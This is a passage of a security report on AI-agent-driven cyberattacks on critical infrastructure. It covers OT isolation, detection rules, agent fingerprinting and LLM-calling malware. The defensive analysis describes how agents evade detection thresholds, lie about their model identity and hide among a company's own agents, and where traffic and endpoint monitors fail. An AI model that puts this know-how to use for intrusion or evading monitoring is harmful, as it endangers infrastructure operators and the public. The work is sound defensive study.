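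The American guidance goes further than disconnecting the office network. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* describes planning to run without reliable telephones, internet access or suppliers. Neither country expects operators to start by disconnecting everything. In iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*, an Australian official calls full disconnection "probably the last measure of resilience". A plant might first close supplier connections, then cut the link to the office, and finally disconnect everything.

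In the 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack, the intruders hit the company's IT systems, but the company shut down 8,850 km of fuel pipeline as a precaution, and the US East Coast had shortages for a week. A company that has practised running its operational technology (OT) without its IT systems has a better option than shutting down.

Such practice often reveals hidden dependencies. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026) lists shared account directories, name servers, clocks and backups. If operators' screens check passwords against a server in the office, cutting the link to that server could lock the operators out. Suppliers are another difficulty. A security executive quoted in an article on longform.social says most operators can't list the third parties they depend on.

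Manual operation mainly requires extra labour. Suppose a water company has 40 unstaffed pumping stations, and without remote control someone has to visit each one every four hours. If a visit takes half an hour including travel, the company needs five people on duty day and night. Covering those shifts takes 21 full-time workers who know how to run a pump by hand, for up to three months. Office processes are also disrupted, because any automatic data exchange across the severed connection has to be done on paper or stop.

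Isolation doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, and malware may be set to act later. The Australian guidance therefore pairs isolation with rebuilding from tested offline copies of the controllers' software and settings. A plant that stays isolated also falls behind on patches, and outside experts can see less of what is happening in it. WaterISAC says complete physical isolation of every site isn't feasible for many water utilities, but they can still remove the hidden dependencies and treat any link through a telephone company as hostile. Whether software should ever isolate a plant automatically depends on what the process does when it loses its connections.

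### Small operators

Most of these measures require staff that a small waterworks doesn't have. *How to Apply the NCSC/CISA 2026 Guidance*, by Waterfall Security, which sells one-way gateways, acknowledges that the smallest sites generally lack the expertise to understand the connectivity guidance. Such sites are still targets. Two weeks before the Siemens advisory, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 US states reported intrusions, allegedly by Iranian hackers, according to Greig.

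Operators can outsource much of their monitoring. O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* that Scotland has a £13 million purchasing framework through which all 32 of its councils can buy security operations centre services. Neighbouring utilities could jointly buy monitoring for their operational technology (OT), with a sensor at each plant and one team that knows the equipment. Britain's NCSC runs an Early Warning service, which alerted 8,500 organisations to suspected compromises in the year to August 2026. In the United States, CISA's free scans can find exposed systems, WaterISAC passes on warnings, and the volunteer project DEF CON Franklin pairs security specialists with small water utilities.

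Shared monitoring has its own weaknesses. An outside team can raise the alarm, but someone on site must be able to close a valve, so the team must be able to phone a qualified local person at night. The team's connection to each plant also gives attackers another way in, though a one-way link removes most of that risk. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) warn that AI agents could strike many organisations and sectors simultaneously, and a monitoring centre sized for one incident a week would then have to choose whom to help.

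A small operator can do the most valuable work before it buys any monitoring. A sensible order would be:

1. Ask every supplier and installer how they connect to the plant, and write down each connection.
2. Take controllers off the internet, and have suppliers' connections switched on only when needed.
3. Change default passwords and turn on the controllers' write protection.
4. Store a copy of every controller's program offline, and test that it can be restored.
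5. Run the plant by hand for a day, then print the instructions.

The first step comes before the others because a manager can do it by phone, and because hidden supplier connections can make the other steps ineffective. The installer may have to carry out steps two to four, and the five agencies advise owners to send their installers the August advisory and ask for this kind of work. The fifth step also helps after a storm or an ordinary equipment failure, so it is easier to justify to a town council than a purely defensive expense.

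### The NCSC forecast and the evidence so far

On 3 November 2026, Britain's NCSC published *Cyber chief* (2026), with a headline that the UK faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports the narrower judgement behind it, which is that attackers will "highly likely" use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. British intelligence assessments usually use that phrase for probabilities of about 80% to 90%. O'Sullivan adds that the agency expects AI mainly to speed up known techniques and doesn't expect attackers to hand whole operations to autonomous systems.

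In June, Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, had forecast more broadly that attackers would be highly likely to use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in critical infrastructure's old technology, according to ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*. Within two months, the Siemens campaign in the United States matched that description.

The recent cases contain the ingredients of a serious AI-powered attack, though not yet all together:

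| Case | Part played by AI | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Polish power grid, December 2025 | None reported | None, as the attack failed |
| Monterrey water utility, January 2026 | Did most of the technical work | None |
| Siemens controllers in the US, August 2026 | Wrote the attack scripts | None confirmed |
| European refrigerators, autumn 2026 | Unknown | Spoiled food |

The Polish attack could have left 500,000 people without electricity in winter, according to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). Britain and the EU blamed Russia's security service for the attack. States evidently want such effects and can pursue them without AI. Canada's September warning comes closest to linking AI with harm to industrial systems, but the incidents involving agentic frameworks that CISA confirmed at infrastructure companies may all have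 stayed in office networks.

The British forecast warrants caution. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC managed 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers between January and May 2026, but the figure doesn't show how many reached OT. An analyst at the security company Bridewell told Infosecurity Magazine in April (*UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances*) that Russian state hackers were not directly targeting British OT in volume. The forecast is also so broad that a criminal gang using a chatbot to improve its ransomware might fulfil it. A water company would learn more from knowing whether an agent that starts in the office network can work out an unfamiliar process and change it to harmful effect, which tests on AISI's industrial range have not yet settled.

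## Collecting logs and writing detection rules

Hardening and patching always leave some ways in, and defenders can notice an intruder who uses one only if their systems keep a record. A log is a system's record of timestamped events, such as sign-ins or connections. A detection rule is a test that a SIEM or EDR product applies to those events, raising an alert when they match. Many systems don't log the most useful events by default, so the first step is to turn that logging on.

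### The records to collect

Sign-in logs show who tried to sign in, from which address, and whether the attempt succeeded. A team that keeps only successful attempts to save storage can't see password guessing.

Machine identities need separate attention because their sign-ins often go into a different log, as they do in Microsoft's Entra ID. According to Focused Hunts, nearly all of the Storm-0940 campaign took place in cloud accounts and applications, so EDR software on the victims' computers had little to record. A victim that collected only its employees' sign-ins could have seen the failed password guessing but not the successful use of the stolen application credential.

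Cloud control logs cover changes to the cloud account, such as new machines, keys and permissions. The FBI saw ARTEX agents make such changes when they created keys for remote access and reserved internet addresses. These logs can also record the dry runs that agents use to test a stolen credential, but they usually leave out reads of stored data. Azure, for example, logs reads from a Key Vault only if the customer turns on that log. Without it, a victim might never learn which passwords an agent took.

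On individual machines, EDR software records each program that starts, the program that started it and the full command. The full command matters because agents use the same programs as administrators. In the FBI's cases, agents ran one script after another against domain controllers in PowerShell, Windows' scripting language. A record showing only that PowerShell had started would not distinguish this activity from routine administration.

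DNS logs list the domain names that each machine looks up, and firewall logs show where data went and how much. The FBI found ARTEX agents querying a public service that gives the location of an IP address, apparently to learn where the victim was. Contact with such a service is suspicious when it comes from a database server, though an employee's browser might contact one in normal use.

All of these logs need accurate timestamps. A rule about two events 30 seconds apart can fail if the machines' clocks differ by a minute. Some cloud services also deliver their logs several minutes late, which delays detection. If a vault's log arrives ten minutes late, a rule that relies on it can't catch a five-minute theft in progress.

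### Keeping the records out of an intruder's reach

An intruder with administrator rights on a machine can delete its logs or stop it from writing any. CISA therefore wants logs on a separate platform that the defenders watch and protect. If each machine sends a copy of every event there within seconds, an intruder who later wipes the machine destroys only the local copy.

The platform is separate only if its administrator accounts don't depend on the company's main account directory, which an intruder may take over. Write-once storage helps because even an administrator can't change or delete a record before a set date.

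The intruder can still stop logs from being sent, so missing logs should raise an alert too. If a server that normally sends hundreds of events an hour sends none for ten minutes, either it has failed or someone has disabled its logging, and both need attention.

A team can search only as far back as its logs go. When the FBI published a list of suspicious addresses on 5 December, a company with 30 days of logs could search back to 5 November, but the FBI dates the campaigns to October or earlier. Storage costs money, so a sensible compromise might be to keep sign-in and cloud control logs, which are fairly small, for a year and the larger traffic records for a month.

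### The published signs of an agent

The FBI's December notice lists the first five signs in this table. CISA also mentions bursts, and adds disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. Each sign has innocent causes, so the table gives an example, along with a detail that would make the sign more suspicious.

| Sign | Innocent cause | More suspicious when |
|---|---|---|
| Burst of activity | A nightly backup | The account or machine is usually quiet |
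| Several APIs called in quick succession | A mobile app loading its home screen | The caller has never used most of them |
| Failed requests rapidly reworked | A programmer fixing a bug | The requests come from an unfamiliar address |
| New credentials used at once | Automatic installation of software | The first use comes from outside the company |
| Accounts created within seconds | A university enrolling students | The accounts have administrator rights |
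| Security tools switched off | Planned maintenance | Nobody has a work order |
| Unusual outgoing traffic | A new cloud backup service | It starts just after an odd request to the same server |

Outgoing traffic can be an early sign of an attack as well as a late one. CISA points out that the frameworks may contact outside services while they are still exploiting a flaw, before they have any data to steal.

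None of these signs proves that an AI is acting, but an alert is still justified because a stolen key is just as urgent if a person is using it. The signs also fit a company's own AI agents, which may call many APIs and rework their failed requests all day.

Focused Hunts rates how hard each trace of the Storm-0940 campaign is to detect. It rates an application that gives itself an administrator role or adds new credentials as easy to detect, and bursts of failed sign-ins as moderately hard. A supplier's application that lists a customer's users and roles is hard to detect, presumably because many such applications do this for ordinary reasons.

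One of the clearest signs was that the stolen credential was used to sign in to hundreds of tenants within minutes. Each customer saw only the sign-ins to its own tenant, so only an organization that could see many tenants, such as Microsoft or a security company with many customers, could see the pattern.

### Two rules in plain language

A sign becomes a rule when someone gives it numbers. The thresholds below are illustrative starting points, and a team would adjust them by running each rule over a month of its own logs and counting the alerts. The password rule turns bursts of failed sign-ins into a test:

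A detection rule should raise an alert if sign-ins from one internet address fail on 20 or more different accounts within 10 minutes. The alert should become urgent if any account then signs in successfully from that address within 24 hours.

Storm-0940's password guessing targeted about 41 accounts per organisation on average, so the rule would probably have fired in most of the eight organisations. It might have missed a small law firm with fewer than 20 accounts. It would also give false alarms at a company where hundreds of employees share one office IP address and all have to change their passwords on the same day. The team could set a higher threshold for that address, but exempting it completely would stop the rule from detecting an intruder who guesses passwords from inside the office.

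An attacker who knows the threshold can stay under it and, at 19 accounts every ten minutes, still try more than 2,700 accounts a day from a single address. The FBI also found scripts that sent password guesses through proxies, so each guess can come from a different address. A second rule should therefore count the accounts with failed sign-ins across the whole organisation in an hour, regardless of address, because using proxies doesn't lower that count.

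The application rule combines several signs of a stolen machine credential:

A detection rule should raise an urgent alert if an application signs in from a network it has not used in 90 days and, within 10 minutes, tries to read a password store, changes and resends a failed request within 60 seconds, adds a credential, or gives any account an administrator role.

In the intrusion that began with a key on GitHub, the agent's requests to the vault failed at first and succeeded about 28 seconds later. If the vault's log included failed requests and arrived without delay, this rule would have fired before the agent got any data. Twenty-eight seconds is too short for a person to read an alert and act on it, but an automatic response might be fast enough.

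The rule could also have helped against Storm-0940. If the ConnectWise application was using an unfamiliar network when it gave itself an administrator role in one customer's tenant, the rule would have alerted that customer almost two and a half hours before the sweep through other tenants. To protect anyone else, the customer would have had to realise that the supplier was the source and reach someone there in the middle of the night.

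The application rule fails if the intruder works from a server that the application normally uses. It also produces many false alerts when a company moves its software to a new data centre, because every application then signs in from a new network and fetches its passwords. The team can suppress those alerts for the planned hours of the move, provided the suppression ends automatically.

### The word "artex" and the FBI's addresses

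Some indicators of compromise need no thresholds. The FBI says that the word "artex", as in "artex-auth-pentest", may appear in file names and in the user agent, a label that a program sends to a web server to identify itself. A rule that searches for the word takes a minute to write and should almost never give a false alarm, so it is worth having for any organisation with web logs.

The FBI warns that attackers may change the user agent after the first reconnaissance, sometimes to a label that combines the target's own domain name with a reassuring word such as "authorized" or "security-scan". A rule that matches "artex" in the user agent should therefore also record the sender's address and keep tracking it after the label changes. If a visitor's label describes an authorised scan and the company hasn't scheduled one, the label is suspicious. A company that exempts its own scanners from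 alerts should identify them by something harder to copy than the user agent.

The notice also lists 102 internet addresses (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*), but attackers can abandon an address almost as easily as a label. *Artex AI attack consoles* (Alum, 2026) reports that many of the consoles Censys found were on rented servers built from templates, so an operator can set up an identical server elsewhere with little effort.

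Half of the consoles in Intezer's count were reachable for eight days or less, which gives a rough idea of how fast such a list goes out of date. If attackers gave up the 102 listed addresses at that rate, only about eight would still be in use after a month. This is only an illustration, because an address can stay in use after its console is no longer reachable.

Blocking an attacker's old IP addresses can also do harm, because a cloud provider may have since given them to a legitimate business. The FBI therefore tells organisations to check each address against current evidence before blocking it.

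The list is more useful for searching old logs. If a successful sign-in came from one of the addresses in October, the team has a strong lead, even if the attacker stopped using that address weeks ago. The search takes minutes and can uncover an intrusion that no rule caught at the time.

### The base-rate problem

Rules based on behaviour stay useful longer than rules based on names and addresses, but they also match innocent activity. Because almost all activity is innocent, even a small error rate can swamp a team with false alerts. Suppose a company has a million sessions a day, ten of them hostile, and its detector flags 99% of the hostile sessions and 1% of the innocent ones. It will catch all ten on most days, but it will also raise about 10,000 false alerts a day.

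The share of alerts that are true depends on the fraction of sessions that are hostile (h), the fraction of those that the detector catches (c) and the false-alarm rate (f):

> share of true alerts = hc / (hc + (1 − h)f)

With h at one in 100,000, nearly everything depends on f:

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
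| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

If each alert takes ten minutes to investigate, a false-alarm rate of 1% would keep more than 200 analysts busy for eight hours a day. At 0.001%, one analyst could handle all the alerts in a morning. AI can sort alerts much faster than people, but the proportion of false alarms among them is the same.

A less sensitive detector can therefore help the team find more hostile sessions if it raises far fewer false alarms. Suppose the team can investigate 100 alerts a day. If it picks them at random from the 10,000, it finds a hostile session about once every ten days. A detector that catches only half of the hostile sessions but has a false-alarm rate of 0.001% produces about 15 alerts a day, so the team can investigate them all and find five hostile sessions every day.

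The usual way to lower the false-alarm rate is to require several signs at once. If two unrelated signs each appear in 1% of innocent sessions, both will appear together in 0.01% of them. But signs are often related. A newly installed backup service, for example, may cause a burst of activity, use a new credential and send gigabytes to an unfamiliar address on the same night. The company therefore has to measure a combined rule's false-alarm rate from its own logs.

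The defender also gets more than one chance to detect each intrusion. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* describes intrusions with more than 270 commands in an hour. If a rule recognised 1% of such commands, and each command had an independent chance of triggering it, the rule would fire at least once in 93% of intrusions with 270 commands. With 27 commands, the figure would fall to 24%. A narrow rule that rarely gives false alarms is therefore likely to catch an agent that runs many commands, but much less likely to catch one that learns to do the same work with fewer.

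### The dispute over existing detection

A central disagreement about detection is whether agents will stay noisy. CISA says the frameworks do not change attackers' techniques, and the NCSC sees no new capability in them. If they are right, rules written for human intruders should also catch agents. Mittelsteadt and colleagues, most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argued in May 2026 that much of today's detection could fail.

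Detection depends on repetition. An analyst who has seen an attacker's file, address or habits once can recognise them the next time. Defenders have even caught intruders who used only the victim's own software by recognising their habits. An AI agent could write new code for each victim, change its tactics and keep each kind of activity below the level that raises an alert. It could also hide among the AI agents that companies use to administer their own systems.

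They cite PROMPTFLUX, malware that Google documented in 2025, as an early example. One version told a language model to rewrite the malware's entire source code every hour, which would make a list of known file hashes useless almost immediately. They accept that early research has found some recognisable traces of agents, but expect those traces to change as models and tools do.

The autumn cases mostly support CISA and the NCSC. The FBI matched ARTEX's behaviour at each stage to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of known attack techniques. Agents tried four established methods of reaching domain controllers, and endpoint protection blocked them. Huntress also found careless traces, including "zz" strings and leaked identifiers from the framework.

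Attackers also seem to be choosing speed over stealth. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that they are adopting multi-agent frameworks to complete the stages of an intrusion faster. Microsoft likewise describes six groups using ARTEX to speed up work they were already doing.

Some evidence suggests that agents can also avoid notice. Storm-0940's password guessing was noisy and failed, but its use of the stolen credential succeeded and, as Focused Hunts notes, blended in with the supplier's normal traffic. ARTEX agents were already looking for unmonitored machines, specifically Windows machines without CrowdStrike's software. The changing user agents are a simple form of the variation that Mittelsteadt and colleagues predicted. But none of the best-documented cases shows an agent deliberately slowing down to stay below a detection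 threshold.

That absence is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agencies can only describe attacks that somebody noticed. If one agent in ten were quiet enough to go unnoticed, the agencies would still describe agents as noisy. Investigators might learn of the quiet ones much later, for instance when stolen data appears for sale.

The two sides could also both be right, because they are making different claims. Guessing a few common passwords against many accounts is the same technique whether the attempts come at 2,900 a minute or at one an hour from each of a thousand addresses. If attackers switched from the first to the second, CISA's claim that nothing had changed would be true of the technique, but the password rule would have stopped working, as Mittelsteadt and colleagues say.

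An agent can also work slowly much more easily than a person can. At one command every ten minutes, 270 commands take 45 hours. Few human intruders would spend two days that way, but software can wait and attack hundreds of other networks in the meantime. The slow pace gives defenders more time, so a security team that needs three hours to respond has a good chance of stopping a 45-hour intrusion. Rules that count events over a week as well as over ten minutes would help the team notice it.

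CISA and the NCSC have the stronger argument about this autumn's attacks, at least where the victim was collecting the right logs. The disagreement matters more for the rules that a team writes next. Any rule based on the rate of activity will become less effective if agents learn to act more slowly. Rules that detect rare and serious events will be less affected, because a single event, such as an application giving itself an administrator role, is just as visible when an agent works slowly.

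Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, doubts that even perfect detection would be enough. He argues in Zorz (2026), *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, that an alert may take seconds but the decision to take a working system offline can still take an hour. He would rather limit what attackers can reach to the minimum that people need for their jobs. The FBI expects the noisy traffic from the ARTEX tool to set off alerts, but it also warns that defenders may have little time to act on them.

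## Telling an AI agent from a person or a script

A good detection rule for stolen credentials raises an alarm whether a person, a fixed script or an AI agent is using them. Knowing which one it is still helps defenders decide how to respond. A person may leave stolen access unused until the next day, while an agent may act within seconds and try every other system it can reach. It also helps defenders choose traps, since text written to mislead a language model has no effect on a script. If defenders can identify the model, they can ask its provider to find and close the attacker's account.

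Trying to tell an agent from a person or a script should not delay containment. In the Storm-0940 campaign, ConnectWise had to disable the stolen credential whether an agent or a script was using it.

What defenders can observe depends on where the agent and its model run. They may see the agent's requests and commands at the target, its encrypted traffic with the model on the network, or its program on the endpoint (the computer it runs on).

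| Where the agent and model run | At the target | On the wire | On the endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the attacker's side, as with ARTEX | Yes | No | No |
| Agent inside the victim's network, model outside | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both on one machine inside the network | Yes | No | Yes |

ARTEX runs on the attacker's server, so its victims can usually judge it only by what it does at the target. Traffic analysis and endpoint detection are more useful against agents already inside the network, such as employees' unapproved assistants or malware that calls a model.

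### Signs at the target

People, scripts and agents tend to differ in their pauses, their reactions to errors and what they write:

| | Person | Fixed script | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Irregular, from seconds to hours | Very short or regular | Often a few seconds, while the model writes |
| After an error | Reads it, then tries something else | Repeats the request or skips it | Sends a corrected request within seconds |
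| Commands and text | Short, sometimes mistyped | The same every time | Long, fluent and newly worded |

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) includes a log that shows all three differences. The model Kimi K3 was attacking a decoy service that required written notes before releasing any keys. When the service rejected one note as insufficient, Kimi K3 sent a completely new 62-word note nine seconds later. A fast typist would have needed more than half a minute, and a fixed script could not have written a new note.

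These signs can mislead. A person can paste in text from a chatbot, and an agent can write a script and run it, as Claude did at the Monterrey water utility. The target then receives traffic with a script's timing, and the agent's involvement shows only between runs, when the script runs again with its last mistake corrected. An analyst who looks at a single burst could easily miss this, so it helps to compare several bursts from the same source.

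### Identifying the model and its harness

Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services to identify the model and harness behind an attack. The decoys offer something valuable, such as the keys to a company's servers, and require the agent to give revealing information in return. In one, the agent has to enter the name of its model in a field that looks like a normal part of the connection, then write several notes to justify its request.

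The researchers tested 15 models, mostly in three popular harnesses, on seven kinds of attack. The agents often gave false model names. On one decoy, 13 of the 15 models claimed at some point to be the same retired version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers made a list of retired models and common placeholders, and accepted the first name an agent gave that wasn't on the list. This identified the right model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% when they accepted the first name given.

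If an agent gives no acceptable name, a classifier counts short sequences of letters in its notes and compares the result with a stored profile of each model. Using both methods, the researchers identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs on two decoys, even when the harness or the type of attack was new to the classifier.

Most of this success came from agents that gave their real names. The classifier was right 45% of the time on one decoy and 54% on the other when it used the writing alone. Guessing among 15 models would be right 7% of the time, so the writing contains a signal, but a team that relied on it would be wrong about half the time.

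An attacker can also tell the agent to lie about which model it is. When the researchers did this with six models, the agents gave the false name in 92% of runs, and accuracy fell from 95% to 8%. Accuracy recovered to 79% when the researchers trusted a name only if they had a writing profile for that model. But the false names all belonged to models without profiles, which made the lies easy to catch. The six models also seem to have been easier than average to recognise, because the classifier identified them from their writing 81% of the time when they weren't lying.

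Harnesses leave different traces. Some hide passwords from the model by cutting out the middle, so an agent that tries to sign in with a shortened password is probably using one of those. Harnesses also differ in how long they let a command run and whether they run several at once. One decoy keeps a request waiting for 150 seconds and records when the caller gives up. The researchers used such differences to pick the right harness out of four in 92% of runs, but in about half of those runs they relied on weaker clues that could have come from the model instead of the harness.

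Reported accuracy is higher on easier tests. Pasquini and colleagues describe an earlier system, Trace, that recognised the model family from an agent's shell commands in 98% of sessions, but the test covered only seven models and one scenario.

All of these tests assume that the intruder is an agent. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026), which identifies browsing agents from their actions on a web page, likewise assumes that another method has already ruled out a human visitor. If a person wrote the notes for one of the decoys, the classifier would match them to whichever model writes most like that person. Defenders therefore need to determine whether the intruder is an agent before they try to identify which one, and a high score on identifying the agent doesn't help them determine whether it is one.

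### Encrypted traffic

Encryption hides what an agent and its model send each other, but not the size, direction or timing of the packets. Model services usually send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it, so the timing of the packets reflects how fast the model produces text. An agent also creates a repeating traffic pattern, because it asks the model what to do, runs a tool, sends back the result and asks again.

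*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentPrint, a system that uses these patterns. It divides traffic into short time slices, counts the packets and bytes in each, and passes the counts to a neural network. AgentPrint picked the right agent out of 50 in 86.7% of cases and correctly identified what the agent was doing, such as searching the web or generating an image, in 94.1%.

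The researchers present this as a privacy threat because an eavesdropper could use it to guess a person's occupation. A company that monitors its own network this way would learn similar things about its staff.

The results depend heavily on test conditions. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten small open models and identified which model was in use with 97.7% accuracy. The best clue was the pattern of bursts, which are runs of packets in the same direction. Using burst measurements alone was almost as accurate as using all 168 measurements.

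Accuracy fell when conditions changed:

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 20 candidate models instead of 5 | 98.5% | 92.2% |
| Extra instructions around each prompt | 93.2% | 69.5% |
| A different setting for the model's randomness | 93.2% | 75% at worst |
| Agents that coordinate in a different way | 83% | 52% |

The last row is about recognising the task a team of agents is working on, and the other rows are about recognising the model. In every test, the right answer was one of the options the classifier had trained on, but a real network would also carry traffic from models that were not in its training data.

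Recognising an agent is also easier than telling whether it is doing harm. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 existing traffic-analysis methods on a dataset of 3,114 agent runs, covering 17 ordinary tasks and three malicious ones. All 13 methods were more than 90% accurate at separating malicious runs from harmless ones.

That figure means little, because the test contained 189 harmless runs and only 20 malicious ones. A detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 90.4%. One method got the same score while catching three of the 20 malicious runs, and seven of the 13 methods caught fewer than half.

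Detection depended heavily on the type of attack. Most methods recognised attacks on a website well, because scanning and break-in attempts create unusual traffic. But four methods missed every run in which the agent wrote malicious code or tried to get around a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted programs. In both cases the agent calls its model, writes a file and runs it, which looks like ordinary programming from outside, and the packets contain little evidence of what the code is for.

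Some methods did better on all three malicious tasks. One of them, Deep Fingerprinting, caught 17 of the 20 malicious runs, with two false alarms among the 189 harmless ones. With so few malicious runs, however, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 97%. Its false-alarm rate of about 1% would also produce far too many alerts on a busy network, for the base-rate reasons given earlier. Traffic analysis might help investigators choose which machines to examine first, but it is too unreliable to be the only reason for disconnecting one.

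### Programs that call a model and run commands

An agent on an endpoint typically contacts a model service and then runs commands. Security software can see both actions, but neither is suspicious on its own, because chat applications also contact models and package installers routinely download files and run commands.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, explain why a program's behaviour isn't enough to identify an agent. Suppose a script sends requests to a model service and runs a command after each reply. If its author replaces the model's address with that of an ordinary software library, the new script, which Canale and Soulis call a behavioural twin of the first, still connects and starts programs in the same pattern. A detector that looks only at this pattern must either flag both scripts or miss both.

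Their own detector, an open-source program for Windows, therefore also checks each program's network connections against a catalogue of 184 entries for model services. If a program is connected to one of these services and has started a command shell, directly or through another program, the detector reports a probable agent. It also looks for installed AI tools and their settings.

Canale and Soulis tested the new detector on 12 artificial agents and nine harmless workloads, three of which were behavioural twins of the agents, and ran the test five times. The detector flagged none of the harmless workloads, while two simpler rules that ignored the model's address flagged every twin. It found ten of the agents in every run and the other two in three of the five runs. The test favoured the detector, because it used a single computer and Canale and Soulis had already corrected mistakes exposed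 by earlier tests.

The detector also failed in three cases designed to be difficult:

- an agent that reached its model through an intermediate server missing from the catalogue;
- an agent that ran for only five seconds;
- an agent inside the Linux system that Windows can run alongside its own programs.

The detector can also miss agents that run only briefly. It recognises many model services from Windows' temporary record of recent domain lookups, and the relevant entries can disappear within one to five minutes. It normally scans once an hour, so an agent that runs for five minutes at a random time has only about an 8% chance of being active during a scan.

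This makes the detector better suited to its intended job of finding assistants that employees installed without permission than to catching someone who is hiding. But a security team could apply the same idea in its EDR software, which works continuously. For example, a rule could raise an alert whenever a program on a database server contacts a model service and starts a shell within the next minute.

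### Malware that calls a language model

Some malware sends requests to an outside language model while it runs instead of carrying its own. The best-known example is LAMEHUG, which the Russian government-backed group APT28 used against Ukraine in 2025. According to Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload*, it arrived as an email attachment disguised as an AI image generator. While the victim tried out the generator, a background process requested Windows commands from a language model.

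Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) calls the LAMEHUG malware PROMPTSTEAL. The malware prompted a Qwen model on Hugging Face for commands to list details of the computer and copy the victim's documents. It ran the commands without checking them and sent the results to the attackers. This was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. LAMEHUG was far from an autonomous cyber-agent, because its prompts were fixed and it didn't use the results to choose its next step.

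PROMPTFLUX, malware that prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code, was less advanced than its reputation suggests. Google found that it was still in development and couldn't compromise a network. In one version, its author had disabled the function that replaced the old code with the new.

Malware of this kind usually has to carry a key for the model service and the text of its prompts, and defenders can search for both. Researchers at the security company SentinelOne did this with a year of files from VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for checking. SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay* reports that they found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Most of the files were harmless programs whose developers had leaked a key by accident, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*.

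A key alone was therefore weak evidence. The researchers had more success searching for prompts and having a language model judge whether each looked malicious. They found MalTerminal this way, which uses GPT-4 to write ransomware or remote-control code on demand. The Hacker News (2025) reports no evidence that anyone deployed it, so it may have been a demonstration or a tool for authorised testing.

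Later examples depend on outside models in other ways:

- **HONESTCUE**, which Google identified in September 2025, asks Gemini for new code and runs it in memory, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* describes. A scanner that checks only files on disk may miss the code.
- **PromptSpy**, Android malware that ESET reported in February 2026, asks Gemini how to operate the phone's screen.
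- **QUIETVAULT** steals developers' credentials and uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to look for more.

QUIETVAULT is especially hard for defenders to detect because it can use an AI tool that the company has approved. The connection to the model then looks normal, and the best remaining evidence is the prompt or an unfamiliar program starting the tool.

A company can stop much of this malware by blocking model services on machines that don't need them. Providers can also revoke the malware's key, which leaves it without new instructions. Neither measure is complete. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* describes attackers using stolen, free or unprotected model services, so they may have another key ready. Akamai has also found malware that disguises its own communications as requests to a model, so a connection that looks like a model call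 can come from ordinary malware with no AI in it.

The requests that AI-driven malware sends to its model can also give defenders a chance to intervene. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) tested this in a laboratory by hiding markers in a computer's documents. About a minute into an attack, AI-driven ransomware sent some of the marked text to its model. A proxy between the ransomware and the model recognised the marker and blocked all further requests, and the ransomware stopped before encrypting anything. This defence works only if the malware's requests pass through the proxy.

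### When the model runs locally

An attacker who runs the model on the victim's own machine doesn't need an outside service. The malware needs no key from a provider, there is no model traffic on the network to analyse, and no provider can see the prompts or close an account. Anthropic was able to expose the GTG-1002 campaign in 2025 largely because the attackers were using its service.

ESET found PromptLock, an experimental ransomware program, in August 2025. SonicWall reports that it uses gpt-oss:20b, a model that anyone can download, through an interface compatible with Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. If the model runs on the victim's machine, defenders can look for its large files and heavy memory use, and for the prompts contained in the malware. If the attacker runs the model on a separate server, defenders can still see the connection, but the server's address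 won't be in any catalogue of model services.

Canale and Soulis's detector found an agent that used a local model, because the model's server used Ollama's standard port and the agent started a shell. But these signs may become harder to detect as models shrink. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (2026) studies whether a very small model could run inside the malware. Such a model would need neither a separate server nor gigabytes of memory.

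Traffic analysis also loses some evidence when the traffic between agent and model isn't visible. Li and colleagues repeated one of their tests, identifying the general kind of work an agent was doing, without that traffic. Average accuracy fell by only about four percentage points, because the agent still had to fetch web pages and contact other systems.

A local model changes very little for the victim of a framework like ARTEX. The victim already couldn't see the model on the attacker's side, and can still see the agent's pauses, corrections and writing because the agent has to send its requests to the target.

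### From laboratory results to working networks

Most laboratory tests leave out the agents that a company uses on purpose. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's survey of nearly 10,000 developers' computers, in which 51% had software for connecting AI agents to outside tools. Suppose 400 of a company's 1,000 developers run coding agents, and an attacker's agent is on one other machine. A perfect agent detector would raise 401 alerts, only one of them for the attacker's agent.

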